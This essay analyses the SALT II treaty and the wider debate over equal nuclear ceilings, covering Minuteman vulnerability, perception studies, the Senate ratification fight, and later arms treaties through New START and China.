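The treaty's critics thought equal totals concealed a dangerous Soviet lead. *The United States and SALT*, a 1979 broadcast, includes the charge that the treaty "only appears to be equal". Paul Nitze, who had represented the Defense Department on the SALT delegation, made the most detailed case. He wrote to Carter in March 1977 that cutting launchers below the Vladivostok ceilings would increase the danger of nuclear destruction unless the cuts also brought Soviet throw weight much closer to the American level. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes the letter.

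Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose both countries have N missiles in silos, each with m warheads, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. The attack takes 2N warheads, or 2N/m missiles, which is 2/m of the attacker's force. With three warheads on each missile, that is two-thirds of the force, and with ten it is one-fifth. The share depends on the number of warheads per missile and not on N, so cutting both forces equally does not make an attack any harder. If each country retires its old single-warhead missiles, the average number of warheads per missile rises and an attack becomes easier.

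The actual forces were worse for the United States than this symmetrical case. The Soviet Union could have aimed two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos using 211 SS-18s, which would have left it 97 heavy missiles and all its lighter missiles. The United States needed 2,796 warheads to aim two at each of the 1,398 Soviet silos, but its entire Minuteman III force carried 1,650. Hoehn reported that American commentators thought the ceilings were too high to keep Minuteman safe, but lower ceilings with the same mix of weapons would not have protected it either.

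Heavy missiles were not necessarily the main problem, because a Soviet force of 820 light missiles with six warheads each would have had 4,920 warheads, more than twice what it needed. To protect Minuteman, a treaty would have had to limit warheads or missile size far more strictly. Nitze had proposed similar limits in 1969, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, an earlier chapter of the same biography. Each country would have had 500 ICBMs, none larger than 50 cubic metres. The United States would have had to remove 554 of its 1,054 ICBMs, but the size limit would have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union, which had the larger missiles and little reason to give them up.

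The administration argued that the forces were equal overall, so a Soviet lead in one category mattered little. Brown made this case to critics on the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1979, using statistics to answer their complaints about imbalances (Kaiser, 1979, *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*). Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief SALT negotiator, told The New York Review of Books that some critics focused on Soviet throw weight and neglected the rest of the strategic balance.

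The treaty was a reasonably fair trade. The Soviet Union kept its heavy missiles and the Backfire, and gave up 254 delivery vehicles and any compensation for the forces of America's allies. The United States kept its lead in submarine warheads and bombers, used very little of its ceiling on cruise missiles, and gave up some aircraft it was no longer flying. The treaty also did not create Minuteman's weakness. Kissinger told the senators that the strategic disadvantage came from American choices, including a decision in the 1960s to rely on light missiles.

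Kissinger still wanted the next treaty to give the United States the right to any weapon it allowed the Soviet Union, including heavy missiles, unless Moscow gave up something equivalent. That right would have removed the most visible inequality, but it would not have protected any Minuteman silos.

Even Brown accepted that Minuteman was becoming vulnerable. In his January 1979 report, quoted by Hoehn, he expected the balance after a Soviet first strike in 1982 to be "less favorable than we would wish", though the surviving American forces could still do enormous damage. The Pentagon's preferred remedy was to move a few M-X missiles secretly among many more shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. For this to work, the United States needed more shelters than the Soviet Union had accurate warheads, so a treaty that capped those warheads would help planners decide how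 many shelters to build.

The ceilings helped only to a limited extent. The Soviet Union could have 6,152 warheads on its allowance of 820 launchers if it kept 308 SS-18s and filled the rest with SS-19s, or 8,200 if it used its one new type of light missile to put ten warheads on every launcher. Hoehn added that the ceilings would not really constrain Soviet modernization until about 1983, and that the M-X would not be ready until 1986, after the treaty had expired. He also feared that the Soviet Union would stockpile spare missiles. The treaty limited launchers and banned quick-reload systems for silos and surplus missiles at launch sites, but it did not limit how many missiles a country could store elsewhere.

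The dispute therefore came down to whether the other American forces were enough. In July 1976 Nitze told Carter and his advisers that by the mid-1980s, American retaliation after a Soviet first strike might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. McNamara had judged that the threat of killing a fifth to a quarter would be an effective deterrent. Brown, Cyrus Vance (later Carter's secretary of state) and others at the meeting replied that Nitze's figure was a worst case that rested on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Their objection was strong, because the low figure depended on the Soviet Union getting its people out of the cities or into shelters before the attack. That would have been hard to hide and would have given American bombers and submarines time to disperse.

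Nitze worried less that the Soviet Union would launch such an attack than that its leaders would believe they could. He thought this belief would make them bolder in places such as the Middle East, and that an American president would be the one to back down in the next crisis.

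## Did looking inferior in numbers carry a real cost?

Nitze's fear that Soviet leaders would grow bolder if they thought they were ahead was one version of a wider argument for equal numbers. Kissinger doubted that a few hundred launchers mattered militarily, and Nixon expected Soviet leaders to know the real facts, but both thought that other countries would judge by appearances. The argument has four steps:

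1. Foreign governments and voters notice the published totals.
2. They take the lower total as a sign of weakness.
3. They act on that belief. Allies give way to Soviet pressure, Soviet leaders take more risks, or American voters demand a new build-up.
4. Equal ceilings prevent this.

In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, Nitze wrote that the American delegation had sought "both the reality and appearance of equality". He also asked whether inferiority was easier to tolerate when no agreement had ratified it. People can dispute an estimate of the balance, but a president who signs a treaty with a lower American number seems to accept inferiority.

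Nitze ranked crisis stability above equivalence. Richardson disagreed when the two men discussed it, because the political scientist Samuel Huntington had convinced him that Americans would not long tolerate inferiority. Huntington thought the greatest risk of war would come from an American effort to catch up after the Soviet Union had gained clear superiority.

### What Europeans made of the numbers

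In the 1970s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for two studies of how foreigners judged the US-Soviet military balance. Goldhamer (1977), in *The US-Soviet Strategic Balance as Seen from London and Paris*, examined coverage from 1948 to 1973 in the London weekly The Economist and the Paris daily Le Monde. He chose them partly because political and business elites across Europe read both, and because old articles preserve opinions that people might later misremember. Daniel (1976), in *Défense Nationale Perceptions of the US-Soviet Military Balances*, applied quantitative methods to a French defence journal's issues from 1955 to 1974. Both studies appeared after Ford had secured equal ceilings at Vladivostok, so American officials did not have them when they demanded those ceilings.

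Goldhamer's findings support the first step. Both papers emphasized counts of missiles, warheads and bombers, which are easy to print and probably easy to absorb. The figures came from handbooks such as The Military Balance, from American officials and later from coverage of SALT, so the talks themselves helped make launcher totals prominent.

The second step is much weaker, because the country with more weapons often did not look stronger. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, The Economist wrote of "a majestic Soviet superiority", although the United States was ahead. The paper did not acknowledge until 1962 that both countries had few ICBMs and that the balance still depended mainly on bombers. Later in the decade, many people in the West made the opposite mistake. The American space programme persuaded them that the United States was stronger, just as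 the Soviet Union began to overtake it in ICBMs. When Apollo 8 flew around the moon in December 1968, André Fontaine of Le Monde thought it self-evident that the American military machine was probably just as good.

Le Monde still gave the United States an edge after reporting that the Soviet Union had more ICBMs, because American submarines and MIRVs impressed its writers. This was close to the situation that worried Jackson, but a well-informed foreign newspaper did not draw the conclusion he feared. At times both papers also treated the two countries as equal because each could destroy the other. Many Latin American commentators thought both superpowers were so far above their own countries that the difference between the two was hardly worth mentioning.

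Goldhamer found that journalists sometimes assumed the country whose forces were growing faster was already ahead, which does help the case for equal numbers. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967 while the Soviet Union kept building, so the trend could have made the United States look weaker than it was.

Newspapers are only an indirect guide to what governments think, and Goldhamer's coverage ends the year after the Interim Agreement. That was too soon to show whether an inequality did more harm to America's reputation when it was written into a signed agreement.

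### From opinion to action

A belief that the United States was weaker would have done harm only if someone acted on it. Mahoney (1977), in *European Perceptions and East-West Competition*, looked for statistical links between perceptions and behaviour. He compared how British, French and West German leaders described East-West tension between 1946 and 1970 with the strategic balance, the three countries' behaviour toward the Soviet Union and the share of national income they spent on defence. Mahoney expected perceptions to matter, but he acknowledged that psychologists commonly find only a weak relation between attitudes and behaviour. He also thought the connections in his data too poorly understood to support definite claims about causes. His data covered leaders' views of how tense relations were, not their views of who had more missiles.

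Goldhamer gives examples of impressions that affected what governments did but had little to do with launcher totals. In the autumn of 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev behaved insultingly at the United Nations. His confidence alarmed President Eisenhower and the British and Australian prime ministers, and they held an urgent meeting, although the United States was well ahead at the time.

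In 1956 Soviet officials seem to have tried to look weaker. Marshal Georgy Zhukov told a New York Times journalist that the United States overestimated Soviet strategic air power, and around the same time the head of the US Air Force saw an unimpressive display in Moscow. Goldhamer thought the purpose was probably to get the United States to build fewer B-52 bombers, and it did then cut production. If he was right, a reputation for strength can also hurt a country, because it leads a rival to build more. The perceptions argument covers the harm from looking weak but omits this harm from looking strong.

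Nitze wrote that Soviet leaders in the 1970s judged events by the "correlation of forces", which included psychological, political and economic factors. He thought they were weighing the attempt to impeach Nixon, inflation, oil prices and conditions in Europe and Japan, as well as future military strength. Schwartz (1980), in *Soviet Perceptions of the United States*, thought that Soviet decisions depended heavily on how the Kremlin expected Americans to behave. A lower launcher ceiling could have affected these judgements, but only as one of many factors.

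### Could anyone use a lead?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that a numerical lead was of little use to either side. His 1979 article, *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, defended assured destruction, the standard McNamara had used. When both countries meet that standard, military superiority no longer guarantees victory. Each has good reason to fear devastation, and only a true first-strike capability could remove that fear.

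In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis criticized officials for asking which country would come out of a nuclear war ahead. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, had wanted to keep the Soviet Union from being able to do considerably more damage to cities and industry than the United States could. Jervis called this way of thinking "apolitical" because it left out whether the winner would also regret having fought.

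A simple model of a crisis helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a government gains v if its opponent backs down, loses c if there is a nuclear war, and gets nothing if it gives way. Standing firm carries a probability p of war and otherwise succeeds. It is worthwhile if:

(1 − p)v − pc > 0, which means p < v / (v + c)

If a government values winning a dispute at 1 and would lose 99 in a war, it should accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent. If superior forces halved its losses, it should accept about 2 percent, and it could outlast an opponent that accepts only 1 percent. The case for superiority depends on a lead reducing those losses by a meaningful amount. Jervis thought neither country could protect itself, in which case the value each places on the dispute should matter more than superior forces.

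The McNamara figures that Fulbright cited in the Senate support Jervis's view that small leads matter little, since even quadrupling the weapons delivered barely increased the damage to industry. A 38 percent lead in launchers would have made far less difference. A country that could destroy most of its opponent's forces in a first strike would gain more, but equal totals did not prevent a country from having that ability.

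This doesn't fully refute the perceptions argument, because people can act on a mistaken belief. But it means a government worried about appearances could try to correct the belief as well as change the numbers.

### Kissinger's two answers

At a press conference in Moscow on 3 July 1974, Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He asked what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. Five years later he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he regretted the remark, saying it had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". Keith Payne quotes both statements in a 1982 book, reprinted in part by the National Institute for Public Policy, in which he set out to examine whether Kissinger's "rediscovery of the political significance of superiority" was valid.

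Fatigue does not convincingly explain Kissinger's famous question at the press conference. In the months afterward, he told Ford in private that 200 extra Soviet launchers would bring no meaningful advantage. He had also held since at least 1973 that unequal numbers could be politically harmful even if they were militarily unimportant, so his position in 1974 was more consistent than the question suggests.

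In his retraction, Kissinger still said that the arms race would be futile if both countries maintained the balance, so he was not claiming that every lead matters. He warned against the United States dropping out alone, because a younger group of Soviet leaders might then work out what to do with superiority, though he did not say what that might be.

In a speech in Brussels on 1 September 1979, he was more specific about what the United States had lost. He argued that American strategy had relied on superior strategic forces to protect NATO, while the Soviet Union had relied on its local and regional strength, so even equality in strategic forces was a revolution for the alliance. This is a serious argument against parity itself, because if Europe's security had depended on an American lead, equal ceilings would have confirmed the loss of that lead.

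### Did larger arsenals win crises?

Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* tested related claims with data and reached opposing conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, compared states that faced each other in nuclear crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied compellent threats, which are meant to make another state do something or stop doing it, whereas deterrent threats are meant to keep it from acting.

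| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 |
| **Main comparison** | Nuclear superiority or inferiority | Nuclear or non-nuclear threatener |
| **Measure of success** | Winning the crisis | The target gives in to the demand |
| **Result** | Superior states were more likely to win | Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed |

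Kroenig's explanation resembles the crisis model above. He argues that superiority makes a state more willing to run the risk of nuclear war, and that the more resolute state tends to win. He controlled for conventional military strength and for the possibility that superior states enter different kinds of crisis. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the result. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion because they are not useful for conquest and using them to punish another country would also harm the state that used them.

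Both results could be right. A larger arsenal might help a state keep what it has without helping it extract concessions, and a state can win a crisis by doing either. According to Sechser's description of his dataset, *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the main databases of crises and disputes do not separate threats made for these two purposes.

The findings also depend heavily on how a researcher classifies each case. The Cuban missile crisis is often described as an American victory, but Jervis thought newer evidence made it look more like a compromise, because Kennedy was willing to make concessions. With only 52 observations, reclassifying a few cases could change the result. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings partly to this sensitivity, and argues that different crises follow different logics.

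Later work has mostly contradicted Kroenig. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) re-examined the statistical models from the two conflicting 2013 articles and found little evidence that the nuclear balance affected the outcome of crises or compellent threats. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* also casts doubt on the view that the balance matters.

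In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) criticize both camps for paying too little attention to strategic selection, which means that governments choose when to make threats and when to resist them. If a weaker state gives way before its rival has to threaten it, a list of threats will leave out the rival's easiest successes. A low success rate among the recorded threats would then understate the power of nuclear weapons.

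Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject treating crises as interchangeable data points. They use documents and transcripts to argue that leaders in four crises, including Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East war of 1973, regarded superiority as irrelevant or as a source of dangerous pressure. But if crises are too different to compare, statistics cannot show that superiority is useless either. Preble and Ruiz also limit their argument to deterring a nuclear attack on a country's own territory. They accept that threats made on behalf of allies, the subject of Kissinger's speech in Brussels, are much harder to believe.

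A more basic difficulty in applying the two 2013 articles to the dispute over SALT is that neither tests whether a lower published ceiling makes a country look weak, or whether looking weak harms it. Kroenig (2013), in a blog post about the articles, described superiority as an advantage in the size of a state's nuclear arsenal. In 1972 the United States had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but more warheads, so if warheads are the measure, even Kroenig's finding would favour the United States under the Interim Agreement.

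### What equality meant in Moscow

Soviet leaders also cared about how others saw their strength. When McNamara spoke publicly of American superiority in the 1960s, Soviet spokesmen issued what Goldhamer describes as almost frantic denials. Once Soviet forces had caught up, the leaders had a reason to want the United States to acknowledge it. Kosygin pressed the principle of equality on an American senator in 1971, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly secured the phrase "equality and equal security" in joint texts, even where this did not change the numbers.

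When the talks opened in 1969, most American officials believed the Soviets agreed with them that neither country would settle for less than parity. According to Nitze, a minority who had studied Soviet theory and practice expected Moscow to use the talks to gain an advantage. He decided at the first session that the minority had a strong case.

Soviet proposals in 1974 fit the minority's view better. Brezhnev first wanted to extend the unequal Interim Agreement, then asked for 200 more launchers than the United States. A government that valued formal equality above everything else would have asked for equal numbers from the start. But Moscow could want recognition as an equal and still try to keep a larger force. When Ford made equality a condition at Vladivostok, Brezhnev dropped the demand for extra launchers and said both leaders could easily explain equal numbers to their peoples.

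That remark is some evidence that status mattered to the Soviets, but the United States had made a concession in return, and Kissinger attributed other motives to Brezhnev. The Soviet interest in status probably made equal ceilings easier for Brezhnev to accept, but it was probably not why he accepted them.

### A perception that officials helped to create

Leaders who keep calling a number vital can teach other people to see it that way. Goldhamer's evidence lends this objection some support. He found that many of the most negative remarks about American power in the two newspapers came from Americans, who were often arguing over the defence budget. European exaggerations of Soviet strength mostly matched beliefs already widespread in the United States. Laird complained about the American position so often that Le Monde rebuked him. Soviet officials almost never spoke so negatively about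 their own forces.

Budget concerns also discouraged officials from correcting the impression of inferiority, as when Schlesinger asked Kissinger to keep his doubts about the numbers private. This made allies less likely to hear a view that might have reassured them.

A negotiator can reply that a belief matters once people hold it, wherever it came from. By 1974 Congress had asked for equal levels, Ford expected opponents to use an unequal agreement against him, and a speech by Kissinger was unlikely to change that before the next election. This argument is strong for American politics, where senators had put their demand in writing, but much weaker for allied governments, because American officials were predicting the allies' reaction with little evidence that it would depend on launcher totals.

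Even if appearances did matter, equal ceilings only partly solved the problem. The handbooks that journalists consulted listed the weapons each country had, so a right to 2,400 launchers did not raise the American total. When the two governments exchanged figures in 1979, the United States still had 221 fewer delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union. The ceiling could also make a country look weak in a new way if it had fewer weapons than it was allowed, as Kissinger had warned soon after Vladivostok.

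## Did equal ceilings win consent and limit weapons?

Supporters of equal ceilings expected the Senate to approve a treaty more easily if it did not leave the United States behind the Soviet Union, and they expected the treaty to hold down both arsenals. SALT II was the first test of these expectations, and it fell short of both.

### The Senate and SALT II

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. Its totals met the demand Congress had made in 1972, but Jackson, the senator who had written that demand, opposed the treaty. *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reports that before the signing, Jackson and Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had separately told reporters they expected the Senate to amend the text. An amendment would almost certainly have meant long new negotiations with Moscow.

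In July, Brown told the Armed Services Committee that the two forces balanced out. Jackson replied that a team of giants and a team of dwarfs could have the same number of players without being equal. Brown answered that they would be equal if the dwarfs were just as strong and agile. In the same hearing, which Kaiser reported, John Culver of Iowa argued that the treaty's limits on warheads per missile largely cancelled the Soviet lead in throw weight.

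Jackson was now asking for more than the text of his amendment had. *The United States and SALT* describes opponents who said that the treaty fell short of the amendment's standard. They were wrong about total delivery vehicles but had a better case on heavy missiles, which only the Soviet Union could keep. Jackson called signing a treaty that favoured Moscow, for fear of ending up with something worse, "appeasement in its purest form".

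The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty on 9 November by 9 votes to 6, a smaller share than the two-thirds needed in the full Senate. Much of the difficulty came from the Backfire bomber, which the totals left out. According to Croker, opponents made it a symbol because voters could understand it more easily than the other issues. The committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111, an American medium bomber, as half of one. Instead, it made ratification conditional on explicit Soviet agreement that Brezhnev's assurances about the Backfire were legally binding.

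The Armed Services Committee was more hostile. It had no formal role, because the Senate refers treaties only to Foreign Relations, but its hearings from July to October fill 1,610 printed pages. It then discussed the treaty in closed meetings on 18, 19 and 20 December, according to its *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980). Ten of the 17 members voted to issue a report that in effect judged the treaty, and the draft was sharply critical. The other seven voted "present" because they thought the committee should hold hearings without issuing a report. Only seven of the 17 were Republicans, so at least three of the ten votes came from the Democratic side. Croker, who gives the tally, adds that even Carl Levin of Michigan, who supported the treaty, found its Backfire terms unsatisfactory.

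Ratification needed 67 votes if every senator took part. Early in the campaign, Time reported that John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, put 30 or 35 senators "in the iffy column". Glenn himself worried about verification, because the United States had lost the bases in Iran from which it monitored Soviet missile tests. Others wanted opposite things in return for their votes:

- Sam Nunn of Georgia wanted vigorous support for defence spending, according to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.
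- George McGovern of South Dakota wanted a declaration that would shape the next round of talks, with annual percentage reductions and special efforts to control MIRVs. Foreign Relations accepted it unanimously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979).

Nineteen senators also signed a letter expressing serious concerns, according to the Office of the Historian. Rowny, the former military representative on the SALT delegation, recalled in an oral history that the treaty had about 55 votes. He firmly opposed the treaty, so his count may be low.

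The treaty was also running late. In October a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba threatened its chances, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T*. Later that month Robert Byrd, the majority leader, was inclined to support the treaty and predicted a vote before the end of the year (Guidry, 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*). He soon thought it only marginally likely that the Senate would take up the treaty before adjourning on 21 December, and he expected a final vote weeks or even months into 1980, according to *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*.

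The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay consideration of the treaty. The White House (1980) said Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest but that the invasion made it inappropriate to consider the treaty "at this time". Southerland's *Delay on SALT* reported that arms control specialists doubted the Senate would approve it that year, if ever. Ronald Reagan, who had criticized SALT during his campaign, won the presidential election in November, and the Senate never voted on SALT II.

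The invasion explains why the Senate never voted, but the treaty was already in trouble. In a December vote, the Senate would probably have rejected the treaty or amended it heavily. Carter might have gained enough votes by the spring, since he had Byrd's support and could have won over Nunn and others with a larger defence budget.

Both governments then followed the treaty without ratifying it. Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. He accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985 but continued the policy past the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired.

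On 26 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat instead of SALT's standards. According to the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the SALT II treaty, he added that the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly. Parity thus remained American policy after the United States stopped basing its forces on the treaty. That November, the United States exceeded the treaty's ceiling of 1,320 by equipping another B-52 for cruise missiles.

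Reagan opposed SALT II as a candidate but stayed within its limits for more than five years as president. The treaty could not win the Senate's formal consent, but its ceilings were evidently tolerable in practice, partly because they required so little of the United States.

### More warheads on the same number of launchers

The numbers of American and Soviet launchers and bombers barely changed in the 1970s. Kissinger's count in 1973 is almost the same as the figures the two governments declared in 1979. Meanwhile, both countries were putting more warheads on their missiles.

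| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles, 1973 | about 2,260 | about 2,500 |
| Delivery vehicles, June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Warheads added, 1972–79 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| Strategic warheads before the first START treaty (1991) | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 |

The estimate of 3,000 comes from William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research. He told the Foreign Relations Committee on 11 July 1979 that SALT I had had essentially no success in reducing the number of offensive weapons, and that he expected significant increases on both sides under SALT II. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, quoted this testimony in his 1979 New Yorker essay *Reflections: The SALT Process*. Moynihan had served four presidents and heard many reports of progress in arms control, and he was troubled to discover how little the agreements had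 limited.

Moynihan put the Soviet force at about 5,000 warheads and expected it to grow to 12,000 with SALT II or 13,000 without it. On those figures, the treaty would have prevented one-eighth of the growth expected without it.

The ceilings were high because each government refused to give up its main programmes. Carter took office hoping for deep cuts, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), but Moscow rejected his March 1977 proposal. Perry thought Moscow would reject any proposal that stopped it from modernizing its land-based missiles, the only strong part of its strategic forces. The United States had planned a force well below the Vladivostok ceiling.

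A ceiling that nobody reaches still has some value, because it rules out the largest forces a rival might build. But SALT II's limits on warheads per missile did more to restrain warhead numbers than its equal totals did, and a treaty with unequal totals could have included the same limits.

### Did equality encourage a build-up?

Muskie had warned in 1972 that demanding equal numbers could lead both countries to build more weapons. He was wrong about launchers, since the United States added almost none and stayed more than 100 below the 2,400 ceiling. The pressure to match Soviet forces was stronger in the debate over heavy missiles.

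On 7 September 1979, while the Senate was considering the treaty, Carter announced plans for 200 M-X missiles in Nevada and Utah. Each would carry ten warheads, for a total of 2,000, compared with 1,650 on the entire Minuteman III force. Each missile would move among a couple of dozen launching points, and the system would cover an area the size of Massachusetts. Moynihan quoted a statement by the Federation of American Scientists that there was no strategic need to imitate the Soviet preference for large missiles and that SALT had "induced" the hurried decision to do so.

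In a speech reprinted by the State Department, the administration maintained that the United States would need all its planned increases even with SALT, and many more without it. The M-X had a separate military purpose, because Minuteman was becoming vulnerable to Soviet missiles. But the treaty also made new weapons harder to refuse. Carter told Congress that one of the treaty's main advantages was that it would let the M-X go ahead, and Nunn wanted more defence spending in return for his vote. The United States eventually deployed only 50 M-X missiles, renamed Peacekeeper, so the pressure on Carter in 1979 produced a much smaller force than he had announced.

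### Treaties that reduced weapons

Later treaties kept the principle of equal limits but used it in different ways.

| Treaty | Limit for each country | How it counted warheads | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 delivery vehicles from the end of 1981 | No overall warhead limit | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | No need to count them | 93–5 |
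| START I, 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each type of weapon | 93–6 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads | Each country's own method | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Actual warheads on missiles, one for each bomber | 71–26 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty set the equal limit at zero. The Soviet Union had deployed missiles, including the SS-20, that threatened NATO, and the United States had responded by placing missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet command centres in under ten minutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* (2014), each side had reason to reduce the threat because it feared a first strike. To reach zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

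With a limit of zero, negotiators did not have to decide how many single-warhead American missiles equalled one SS-20 with three warheads. Neither country had an unused allowance to fill, and keeping even one missile would have been a violation. The Soviet Union accepted much larger cuts than the United States because both countries would end up with the same number. This solution worked only for a class of weapon that both countries could do without, which excluded their strategic forces. The agreement also came after the United States had deployed hundreds of new missiles that it could trade away.

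START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. It also dealt with Schlesinger and Nitze's complaint about the Vladivostok ceilings. Each country could have no more than 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles. The limit was equal but affected only the Soviet Union, which had to halve its heavy missile force from 308 to 154. The treaty capped each country's throw weight at 3,600 metric tons (about 7.9 million pounds), somewhat above the 6.5 million pounds that Kissinger had once called ideal.

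START I assigned each type of weapon a number of warheads. For missiles, this was usually the most warheads that either country had tested on that type. For bombers, it was much lower than the real capacity. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry 16. A bomber without such missiles counted as one, even if it could carry 16 bombs and short-range missiles. Pifer (2010) explains in *New START* that the United States had pressed for this discount because bombers are slow, can turn back and have to get past air defences.

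These rules could even change which side appeared to be ahead. In July 2009, START I attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States and almost 3,900 to Russia. According to Pifer, the United States had actually deployed about 2,200, while most analysts put the Russian total at 2,600 to 2,700. The United States was about 2,000 warheads ahead by the treaty's count but 400 to 500 behind by these estimates. In 1972, a Soviet lead of about 650 launchers had started a national argument. By 2010, the Obama administration considered strict numerical parity less important than it had been in the Cold War, although it still wanted to avoid large disparities.

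The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had the loosest form of equality. President George W. Bush had already decided to reduce American forces whatever Russia did, and at first he wanted no formal agreement. Vladimir Putin preferred one, and leading senators insisted that any binding agreement be a treaty. Both countries accepted a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not agree on what to count. The United States included bomber weapons stored near their aircraft, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. The two countries had to report their totals only once, at the end of 2012, and New START replaced the treaty before then.

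New START had simpler rules than START I. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, so two missiles of the same type could count as different numbers of warheads. Bombers needed another rule because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on board, so an inspector would have found none. The negotiators settled on counting each bomber as one warhead, a number that the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) calls arbitrary. Fifty bombers that could carry 16 weapons each would count as only 50 warheads toward the ceiling of 1,550 but could deliver 800 weapons.

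These ceilings were also close to existing plans. Pifer noted that the United States could meet them mainly by removing warheads from missiles, and could return to more than 3,000 warheads within months by putting stored ones back. Russia had proposed a limit of 500 launchers, well below the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that the treaty allowed. The warhead ceiling did require some reductions, since it was 30 percent below the top of the Moscow Treaty's range.

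### Was equality responsible for the cuts?

The biggest reductions came when relations improved, and some of them did not depend on equal limits. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew more than 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons from deployment without waiting for a Soviet response. The Congressional Research Service suggests that these withdrawals might not have happened if the United States had waited for Moscow to agree to similar ones, in which case insisting on equality could have delayed disarmament. The whole American stockpile fell from 23,205 warheads in 1988 to 5,113 in 2009, although no treaty limited its total size.

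Inspection made a different contribution, because it let negotiators limit the warheads actually on missiles and not only the launchers. New START allowed ten inspections a year in which a team could choose a missile at random and compare its warheads with the declared number. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, and the inspected missiles were a random sample of the whole force, ten checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one:

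1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Over three years, the chance would rise to about 96 percent. An equal limit on actual warheads means little without such checks, because neither country can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

Equality mattered more for getting agreements than for the size of the cuts. Equal limits gave Russia a sense of equal status after the Soviet collapse, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they gave American presidents an answer to Jackson's old objection. But we can't tell from the votes whether the Senate required equality, because it never voted on a strategic arms treaty with unequal limits after 1972. The unanimous vote was for the Moscow Treaty, which had the vaguest limits and no inspections of its own, and it came when Bush no longer regarded Russia as an enemy.

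Equal limits and inspections also did not preserve treaties when relations deteriorated. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and Russia suspended participation in New START in 2023.

### Three nuclear powers

These treaties limited only the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces. By common outside estimates in 2025, it had about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) links China's reluctance to join a three-way treaty to its smaller arsenal.

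China has traditionally insisted that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. It discussed nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023 but declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A treaty based on current forces would give China the lowest limit, a position somewhat like the one Jackson objected to in 1972.

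New START's warhead limit can illustrate the choices, although it covered deployed warheads and the estimate for China covers its whole stockpile.

| Warheads allowed: US / Russia / China | What would follow |
|---|---|
| 1,550 / 1,550 / 1,550 | China could more than double its force |
| 600 / 600 / 600 | The United States and Russia would have to cut by about 60 percent from 1,550 |
| 1,550 / 1,550 / 600 | Nobody would have to build or cut, but China would formally accept a lower rank |

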